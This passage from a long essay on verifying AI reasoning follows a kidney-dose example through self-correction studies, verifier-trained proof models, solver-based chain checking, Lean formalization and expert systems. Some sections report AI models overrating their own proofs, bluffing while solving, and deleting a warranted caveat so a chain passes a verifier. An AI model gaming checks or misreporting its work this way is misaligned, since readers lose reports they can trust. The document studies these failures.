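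Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off each chain after that answer and prompted the model to work out why the attempt had failed, what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and how to change its approach. The prompt included examples of this kind of reflection. The models then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

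The models could evidently do better than they did by default. But the researchers had picked only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong. Asking a model to explain a failure also implies that its answer was wrong, and a pharmacist who doesn't yet know whether the dose is wrong can't honestly give that hint.

Even a clear verdict may not be enough when a task has many possible answers. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on inventing trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Copying a published question counted as a failure. For each failed item, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and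 tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 had the same kind of fault the model had just written advice about. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Three AI graders scored the items, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

The closest result to the wrong kidney formula case is in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025). Liao, Chen and colleagues took a model's own correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and put the rest at the start of a new chain for the model to continue. In some versions, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 94.8% of the time with the correct opening and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The altered openings still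 contained the correct derivation around the wrong number, but the models usually failed to use it. A chain that opens with the wrong formula gives the model even less correct reasoning to recover with.

Nearly all these counts come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them small. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on a newer open model, MiniMax-M2, and found that it monitored its own work more effectively. The frontier models of 2026 may well double-check better than R1 did, but their developers mostly hide the reasoning chains needed to measure any improvement.

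### Training a model to find faults in its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model for writing mathematical proofs, is the best evidence that training can make self-checking work. Its training could not simply reward correct final answers, because a proof often has no final answer to check. The paper also reports that when a model wrote and graded a proof in one go, it tended to mark the proof correct even where a separate grader easily found flaws.

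They first trained a grader, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader had to list the problems in a proof and then give a score *s′*. If the mathematicians' score was *s*, its reward was

1 − |*s′* − *s*|

A grader can earn full marks under this reward by giving a bad proof the right score of 0 while listing problems that don't exist. So the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score. It also learned from mathematicians' ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing problems lowered the reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy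 in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, so the increase partly shows that the first grader had learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Finally, they trained the model that writes the proofs. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work in the same format. Its reward, if it kept to the format, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-criticism)

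The graders supply the proof score and the quality rating. Working out a few cases shows what the formula encourages:

| Score the proof deserves | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Where the two scores match, the reward assumes a fully accurate self-criticism.)

This formula always gives the writer a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. The prover-verifier games do not reward the writer for pointing out faults in its own work.

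As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. To create these, the researchers had the grader analyse each proof many times and used the second grader to confirm or reject the reported problems. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, rewrote the most promising proofs to address the criticisms, and repeated this up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the best proof. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs,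 which may matter more to a reader than its scores.

DeepSeekMath-V2 only appears to contradict the 2023 finding. It receives no new information while it checks its work, but it had already learned from the mathematicians' scores and their ratings of the criticisms. A proof also contains nearly everything needed to judge it, whereas a dose calculation depends on a drug label and a patient's record. A model can't learn from training on proofs that the patient's creatinine result is a month old. Passing 64 AI checks is also weaker evidence that a proof is correct than passing a formal proof checker, which tests every step mechanically.

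A separate checking step helps strong models even without special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Huang and Yang ran ordinary commercial models in a loop of checking and rewriting. With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, far more than they solved without it.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a similar loop for research mathematics, shown in a diagram in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). One component writes a solution and another examines it. A correct solution goes to the user, one with minor faults goes to a third component for repair, and a badly flawed one goes back to the start.

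*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model checks its finished solution without the reasoning chain that led to it, it recognizes flaws it had overlooked. The paper suggests that training may encourage the model to bluff while solving a problem, or that a long chain may act as misleading support for its own conclusion. If the second explanation is right, withholding the chain can help a checker find flaws.

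On 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. It offered solutions to 29 of them and scored 96% on those. On harder, PhD-level exercises, it offered solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. Feng and colleagues think many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because experts have little time to check them.

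Open research problems were much harder to check. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved, and it returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to judge 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. In the other 50, the model had misinterpreted the problem, often in a way that made it trivial. That run used a weaker model than the one that produced the benchmark scores, but a better proof checker would not have removed the 50, because those proofs were valid.

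Tools reduced some kinds of error. After the model was trained to use web search, it rarely invented papers, but it still attributed results to real papers that didn't contain them. Access to Python reduced calculation errors only slightly, probably because the model already made few of them.

### Reading a revised chain

Suppose the pharmacist opens the chain behind the woman's standard dose and finds this:

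> (140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 33.3, which is above 30, so the standard dose. Wait, let me double-check. 140 − 80 is 60, and 60 × 60 is 3,600. 72 × 1.5 is 108. 3,600 / 108 is 33.3. The laboratory's own estimate is 35, which is close. Confirmed.

All the arithmetic is right, and the laboratory did report 35. The second calculation only rechecks the first one's arithmetic, which was already correct. The laboratory's figure is new information, but it comes from a different equation and is close to 33 only by coincidence, since the full Cockcroft-Gault formula gives 28. The revision makes a wrong dose look better supported without adding the fact needed to correct it.

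In Kang and colleagues' study, the model that reflected most produced 47.8% of its text after its first answer. Reading the whole chain would therefore take nearly twice as long as stopping at that answer, and most of the extra text would repeat what the reader had already checked.

A clean final version saves the reader time but hides where the model changed strategy. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model was right in 28% of the chains in which it changed strategy and 66% of the others, so a visible change is a good reason to check a chain closely. But only about 3% of that model's wrong chains contained such a change, so its absence is little evidence that a chain is right.

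An abandoned attempt can also contain the right answer. Suppose the model first multiplied by 0.85 and got 28, then wrote that the factor was probably unnecessary and settled on 33. A cleaned-up version would show only the 33, but the pharmacist who saw the discarded 28 would know at once which line to look up.

The model's own account of a revision also needs checking. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), an October study of six frontier models, compared each model's explanation of an error with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that they do not always match. A model that explains an error convincingly may therefore still get the next case wrong.

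Chen and colleagues quote a rare reasoning chain in which the reason for a change is easy to check. The model noticed that a triangle's coordinates gave it an area of 81, but the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of the triangle. It concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure and started again without them. A reader can confirm both numbers and see why the model had to abandon its first approach.

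A useful revision record would keep that kind of detail and drop the repetition. For the kidney dose, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the woman's dose |
|---|---|
| The line that changed | Clearance 33.3 became 28.3 |
| New information, and where it came from | The published formula has a factor of 0.85 for women |
| Effect on the answer | Standard dose became reduced dose |
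| Checks that changed nothing, and what they tested | Repeated the division; compared the threshold of 30 with the label |
| Discarded attempts that reached another answer | None |
| Not checked | Whether creatinine is stable |

Software could fill in much of this record without relying on the model's account. Comparing two drafts shows which lines changed, and a log of searches and calculations shows what new information came in between them. The model would still have to explain each change and list what it left unchecked, and readers have more reason to doubt those entries. The experiments above measured models' answers, so they don't show whether readers would catch more errors with such a record. But if the entry for new information is empty, the pharmacist knows that "double-checked" means the model reread its own work, and that someone still has to look up the formula.

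## Checking reasoning against explicit rules and formal proofs

A model that rechecks the woman's kidney calculation needs the right formula to notice that the factor of 0.85 is missing. If someone writes that formula in a form a program can process, the program can check every chain against it in a fraction of a second. It can also check whether each line follows from the earlier ones, however fluent or confident the prose is.

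First-order logic is one such language. It describes objects, their properties and their relations, and joins statements with words such as "and", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". To check a claim against some premises, a program called a solver or theorem prover searches for a situation in which all the premises are true and the claim is false. If no such situation exists, the claim follows. If the premises and the claim cannot all be true, the claim contradicts the premises. Otherwise the premises leave the question open, and the argument is incomplete.

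### Translating a chain step by step

Models write their chains in ordinary language, so the chains need translating first. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, gave that job to a language model and left the logic to a solver called Z3. Their method, VeriCoT, handles each step of a chain as follows:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the program marks the step untranslatable.
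2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the program has accepted so far. If it does, the program records a contradiction.
3. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what the program has accepted. If it does, the program moves on to the next step.
4. If neither is the case, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, in the source document or in common sense, and translates those too.
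5. The solver tests the step again with the new premises. If it still doesn't follow, the program marks it ungrounded.

A chain passes if every step follows. The user then gets a list of the premises in plain language, each with its source.

In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob, and a document grants the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. One step in the reasoning chain is that Charlie is at most 18. The question doesn't give his age, so the language model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step follows from that premise, and Charlie therefore qualifies under the document's rule.

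The example also shows how easily people misread a formula. Feng, Weir and colleagues write that if the chain had given Charlie's age as "at most 15", VeriCoT would have found a contradiction. But the added premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and a boy of 14 satisfies both statements, so the step would fail as ungrounded. To get a contradiction, someone would have to add that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

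### How many chains pass

Feng, Weir and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in three areas: puzzles with invented facts and rules (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and US tax law (SARA). The last column can be derived from the other three.

| Test | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among all chains | Right answers among those that failed (derived) |
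|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On the invented rules, a pass strongly predicted a right answer, as the paper claims. In tax law and biomedicine, chains that passed were right only slightly more often than those that failed, and with about 56 passes in tax law and 86 in biomedicine, chance could explain both differences. A lawyer who used only the verified answers would have had one for fewer than one question in six, and about one in eight of those answers would have been wrong.

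VeriCoT proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises, so a chain can pass with a wrong answer. When the researchers switched off the stage in which the language model adds premises, only 0.6% of the tax chains and 2.9% of the biomedical ones passed. They also had a language model judge the added premises. It rejected about one in six of the common-sense premises in tax law, and found that about one in eight of those attributed to a biomedical source were not supported by the source.

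VeriCoT catches errors that a reader could miss. In one biomedical chain, one step was that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The conclusion two steps later was that the same channels could deliver large drug molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction.

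Feng, Weir and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and asked it to revise. The share of tax chains that passed rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. Revision mostly made the chains easier to verify. In one case, the model had written that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT's logic couldn't express that possibility, so the step failed. The chain passed after the model deleted it. The researchers believe the step was unnecessary, and they may well be right. But a lawyer would want to see a warning like that, and a checker that accepts only definite statements rewards a model for deleting it.

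### The kidney dose in a solver

For the woman of 80, the premises could look like this:

- Record: the patient is a woman, age = 80, weight = 60 kg, creatinine = 1.5 mg/dL.
- Formula, for every patient: clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) × *k*, where *k* is 0.85 for a woman and 1 for a man.
- Label, for every patient: if clearance < 30, the dose is reduced; if clearance ≥ 30, the dose is standard.

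The faulty chain claims a clearance of 33.3 and recommends the standard dose. What the solver finds depends on which premises it has:

| Premises | Result for the step "clearance is about 33.3" |
|---|---|
| Record and full formula | Contradiction, because the premises give 28.3 |
| Record and the formula without *k* | The step follows, and so does the standard dose |
| Full formula, but no sex in the record | Open, because the step needs the premise that the patient is a man |
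| Record only | Open, so the language model has to supply a formula |

The solver detects the missing factor only if its premises include the full formula. If they contain the shorter formula instead, it certifies the wrong dose. In the last row, VeriCoT would prompt its language model for a premise. A model that omitted the factor when it wrote the chain may well omit it again and label the resulting premise common sense, and the chain would pass.

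The method is most useful in the third row, where the error is a missing step. People in Park and colleagues' experiment found missing steps the hardest errors to notice. The solver can't complete the argument without the premise "the patient is a man", and any pharmacist who reads that beside this woman's name will reject it.

The pharmacist now has to approve the premises instead of following the arithmetic. Some premises are the same for every patient: the formula, the threshold of 30, and the assumption that the label's threshold refers to Cockcroft-Gault clearance. A hospital committee could approve these once so that pharmacists don't have to approve them for every dose, though a mistake in one would affect thousands of doses. Other premises are specific to this patient, such as that 1.5 is her latest creatinine result and that her creatinine is steady.

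Someone also has to approve the translation. If it uses "kidney function" for both the calculated clearance and the laboratory's own estimate, the solver may compare the laboratory's 35 with the label's 30 and accept the standard dose. The translation also has to allow for rounding, because 3,600 divided by 108 is 33.333…, and a solver that treats 33.3 as exact will reject the step whichever formula it has.

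### Provers, units and partial proofs

VeriCoT invents premises to fill gaps. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids that risk by testing chains only on tasks that list all the relevant facts. Its program, MATP, uses a theorem prover to label each step as provable, refutable or undecided. MATP then checks whether the provable steps are enough to reach the conclusion, so it can detect a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. The researchers labelled a sample of steps by hand and compared MATP's labels with their own using the F1 measure, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. MATP averaged between 84% and 94% on three sets of logic problems, while GPT-4o, asked to judge the steps directly, averaged between 45% and 49%.

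Before translating a reasoning chain, MATP deletes tentative sentences, such as those containing "possible". If the prover's result for the conclusion contradicts the known answer, which a professional would not have, MATP translates the problem again.

A check that takes less work tests only the kinds of quantities in a calculation. Perrier (2025), in *TYPED CHAIN-OF-THOUGHT*, had GPT-5 write solutions to grade-school problems as small programs. A checker then tested whether each operation had suitable inputs and whether the operations linked the numbers in the question to the answer. Its stricter setting also tested units, so adding dollars to a number of apples would fail. Of the solutions that passed the looser setting, 87.2% were right, compared with 40.9% of those that failed. The paper's main comparison is less believable, because it reports that GPT-5 without the method was only 19.6%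 accurate on problems that much weaker models mostly solve. Something probably went wrong in the baseline.

Unit checks would be useful in a hospital. If someone entered the woman's weight in pounds, as 132, instead of kilograms, the full formula would give a clearance of 62, which calls for the standard dose. A unit check would stop that calculation, but it could not detect the missing factor of 0.85, because that factor has no unit.

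*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a more modest use of a prover. The program checks each inference separately and reports whether it has validated all of them, some or none. It never counts an unproved inference as evidence against the model, because the translation may be wrong. VeriCoT's results support this caution, since the tax and biomedical chains that failed verification reached the right answer about as often as the average chain.

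### The translation gap

A solver tests the formulas it receives, so if a formula mistranslates the original sentence, the solver may approve an argument that the original text doesn't make. Software easily finds translations that break the grammar of the formal language, but a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning is harder to detect. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains that researchers therefore measure both how many translations run and how many of those give the right answer.

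On simple, artificial sentences, MATP's translations were almost perfect. On problems that people had written in more natural English, 96.1% of the translations ran, but the prover's result matched the known answer in only 70.9% of those. Of the individual sentence translations, 88.3% were logically equivalent to a reference translation. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of sentences. If each sentence is right 88.3% of the time and errors are independent, three sentences are all right 69% of the time and five are all right 54% of the time.

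Comparing the solver's verdicts with known answers also misses some mistranslations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions a tool that Singh and colleagues built to find wrong translations that don't change the verdict. Such an error does no harm until someone reuses the formula for another case.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of how faithfully AI systems translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose software checks every statement and proof. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, and two AI judges both found that it matched the original. This rule gave the same result as most human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

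| GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Judged faithful | Compiled but not judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Error messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but they increased the number of misleading ones more than eightfold. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with a different statement. When the model also had search and a drafting tool, 198 translations compiled. People reviewed all 67 that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled did not match the textbook.

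One of the 54 stated that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's library defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors on textbook mathematics. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. An AI judge rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by two other AI agents found real errors in only four. The true number may be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. As errors become rarer, a judge's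 rejections become less informative. If 1% of translations are wrong, and a judge rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only 8% of the translations it rejects are wrong.

Translation errors are most common in incorrect steps, where they do the most harm because they can hide the mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student's small slip left two matrices that could not be multiplied. Lean rejected the literal translation, and the program kept adjusting it until it compiled, which removed the mistake. A translator that knows the Cockcroft-Gault formula could similarly insert the 0.85 factor when a reasoning chain leaves it out.

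Sometimes a translation into formal language goes wrong because the original sentence leaves out a condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that the meaning had shifted in 19% of translations in a pilot study of graduate-level analysis. One of its examples is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so the literal translation is false and a faithful one has to add the word "nonempty". Mathematicians leave the word out because other mathematicians supply it, and clinical guidelines leave out much more for the same reason.

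### What Lean guarantees

Mathematics is the field best suited to formal checking. Its terms have exact definitions, its premises don't depend on experiments, and no later discovery can overturn a valid proof. Mathematicians have also built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean that human experts have checked. Lean's kernel, its proof checker, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

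"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, explains why. One example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, since compiling a statement shows only that it is well formed, but no proof of it would compile.

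The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The code for one paper, on a problem open since 1960, proves only a corollary. Some formal statements also take a long time to read. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

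Even a correct formal proof may leave the written proof unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not follow the argument in the paper. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this worst-case result doesn't show how often ordinary translations into formal language fail. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if it follows a different argument, but readers who want to rely on the written steps still have to check them.

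The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean wrongly accepted it. The disproof also passed an older version of an independent checker because of a second, unrelated bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and colleagues released a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent and the software that runs the checker works correctly.

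### Two AI proofs from November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. He had found it with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper that sets out the argument, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four points:

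- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Only the first point required mathematical judgment, and that work was finished before the proof existed. One independent checker verified the full proof in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The human referees of the Kepler proof spent years on it and still couldn't certify all of it.

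Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't explain why it is true. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. He also noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

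The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture announced on November 6 has been formally verified, and specialists understand it. The theorem implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four specialists then worked through the proof. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), reorganizes it around four main steps, connects each step to earlier research, and proves a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas clearer.

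When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had read and understood it. He also had to correct a public claim that the theorem ended the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. A proof checker cannot catch this kind of mistake, because the mistake is in what people infer from the theorem.

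### Which professional rules a machine can check

A dosing rule is much like a mathematical definition. It takes a few numbers from the patient's record, applies a formula and compares the result with a threshold. Checks for maximum doses, recorded allergies and known drug interactions work similarly. Tax law also has many provisions about amounts, dates and family relationships, which is why VeriCoT could test its method on it. *LEANGUARD* mentions other work by Singh and colleagues that checks clinical reports against formalized medical knowledge.

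A single provision often contains both kinds of rule. To become a British citizen by the ordinary route, an applicant must not have spent more than 450 days outside the United Kingdom in the previous five years, and must be of good character. A program can count the days, but "good character" is what legal philosophers call an open-textured term, which has clear cases and disputed ones that no definition settles in advance. H. L. A. Hart's classic example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. The minister can also overlook a longer absence in special circumstances, so even the 450-day limit is not absolute.

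In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues showed that a computer could run much of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Such a program can leave a person to answer yes or no on whether an open-textured term applies. It then applies the rest of the Act correctly, but it can't help with the question the parties are most likely to argue about. A lawyer's duty to check a filing has the same problem, because people can disagree about what counts as a reasonable inquiry.

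Professions sometimes replace a judgment with a number. The kidney formula assumes that creatinine is steady, which a clinician might otherwise have to judge. International guidelines count a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as acute kidney injury, so a program can test for a rise that large. If the woman's result was 1.0 yesterday and is 1.5 today, the test stops the calculation. If it rose from 1.3 to 1.5, the calculation goes ahead, although her kidneys may be failing. The rule makes the check possible, but choosing the 0.3 threshold still requires judgment.

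Looser instructions are hard to turn into checking programs. *interwhen* (2026), which does this for written policies, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". Someone could define "as soon as possible" as within ten minutes, but a reply after nine minutes may be too slow for someone with chest pain.

Exceptions cause a different difficulty. In first-order logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added, but in medicine and law a new fact can overturn a conclusion. The label's rule gives the woman a reduced dose, but if the drug is an antibiotic and she has a life-threatening infection, her doctor may start with the full dose. To allow this, the rule needs the condition "and no exception applies". Someone must then either list every exception in advance or decide for each patient whether there is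 one. In some other logics, new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, but someone still has to state which facts count as exceptions.

Experts have to be able to read the formal rules they approve, but a hospital pharmacist is unlikely to know Lean or Z3's input language. *VERAFI* (2025), which formalizes rules for financial advice, pairs each formal rule with a plain-language version. This helps only if the two versions agree. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explained computer access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool first uses exact methods to work out which requests a rule allows, then uses a language model to simplify the description. On the hardest task in their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing a rule change from 39% to 93%.

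Access rules are simpler than clinical ones, and the people in that study weren't checking an AI's reasoning. But the approach would suit the kidney dose formula. A pharmacist approving it as code might not notice a missing factor. A summary of what the rule does, such as "men and women with the same age, weight and creatinine always get the same dose", would make the omission hard to miss.

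## Relying on tested black boxes instead of explicit domain rules

Some philosophers now argue that professionals can do without explicit rules, because a black box, whose inner workings its user can't follow, can earn trust through good test results. Expert systems, by contrast, apply rules collected from human experts. One of them, MYCIN, was developed by Stanford researchers in the 1970s to recommend treatments for serious bacterial infections. It also used written rules to calculate drug doses, including doses for patients with poor kidney function. If professions could write down all their knowledge this way, checking an AI would mostly mean reading its rules, but expert systems turned out to be hard to build and even harder to maintain.

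### How MYCIN explained its advice

Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a typical rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule's certainty factor, 0.8, measures how strongly the expert would believe the conclusion if the premises were definitely true.

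MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could do so, treated their premises as new goals, and prompted the doctor for facts it needed. It recorded every rule it tried. In one consultation, the doctor typed WHY when prompted to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN responded that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed three facts already established, and displayed the rule that needed the fourth. The doctor could type WHY again to see why the category was needed, or HOW to see where an established fact came from. For one fact, MYCIN named another rule, and for another it indicated that the doctor had supplied it.

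MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design because the system took them from its record of the rules it had applied. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer.

Bennett and Scott, in *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*, show how MYCIN adjusted a dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a man with poor kidneys. It estimated his creatinine clearance at 42.7, well below its limit of 80. It then calculated how fast his body would eliminate the drug, as a fraction of the normal rate:

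Q = (*a* + *b* × 42.7) / (*a* + *b* × 100)

*a* is the share of the drug that leaves the body each hour by routes other than the kidneys, *b* is how much faster elimination gets as clearance rises, and 100 is the normal clearance for his age. MYCIN gave Q as 0.57. It therefore offered either a smaller dose of about 70 mg every 8 hours instead of 119 mg, or the usual 119 mg every 14 hours, which is nearly the usual interval divided by Q.

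A doctor who asked how MYCIN had calculated the dose saw all of these numbers, and anyone who redoes the division can find a discrepancy in a minute. With the values shown for *a* (0.007) and *b* (0.0022), Q is 0.44, and the smaller dose would be about 53 mg. If *a* were 0.07, Q would be 0.57, so the cause may be only a misplaced zero, and the reader knows which number to look up.

MYCIN also printed a warning when two successive creatinine results showed that kidney function was changing quickly. The calculation for the 80-year-old woman also depends on her kidney function being stable.

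### Why the rules were hard to write and maintain

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that when a user asked "why", MYCIN could show which rule needed a piece of information, but not why the rule was true. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN's rules didn't include that reason. A doctor whose seven-year-old patient has a life-threatening infection needs to know it, because curing the infection may justify staining the child's teeth.

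Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Getting the rules from them had also been difficult. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking them to tell everything they knew was "totally useless" and that discussing specific difficult patients worked better.

MYCIN never entered routine use, although it did well in a blinded evaluation published in 1979. Outside specialists rated 65% of its treatment recommendations acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford specialists it was compared with.

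Rules that are right when written can go out of date. XCON, originally called R1, checked and completed customers' orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Each change could affect how other rules worked. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

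The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which dates from 1976, is unusually stable, but the equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function has changed more than once in the past 25 years. A hospital with a rule for every drug would need someone to notice each change and find all the rules it affects.

### The case for judging a system by its results

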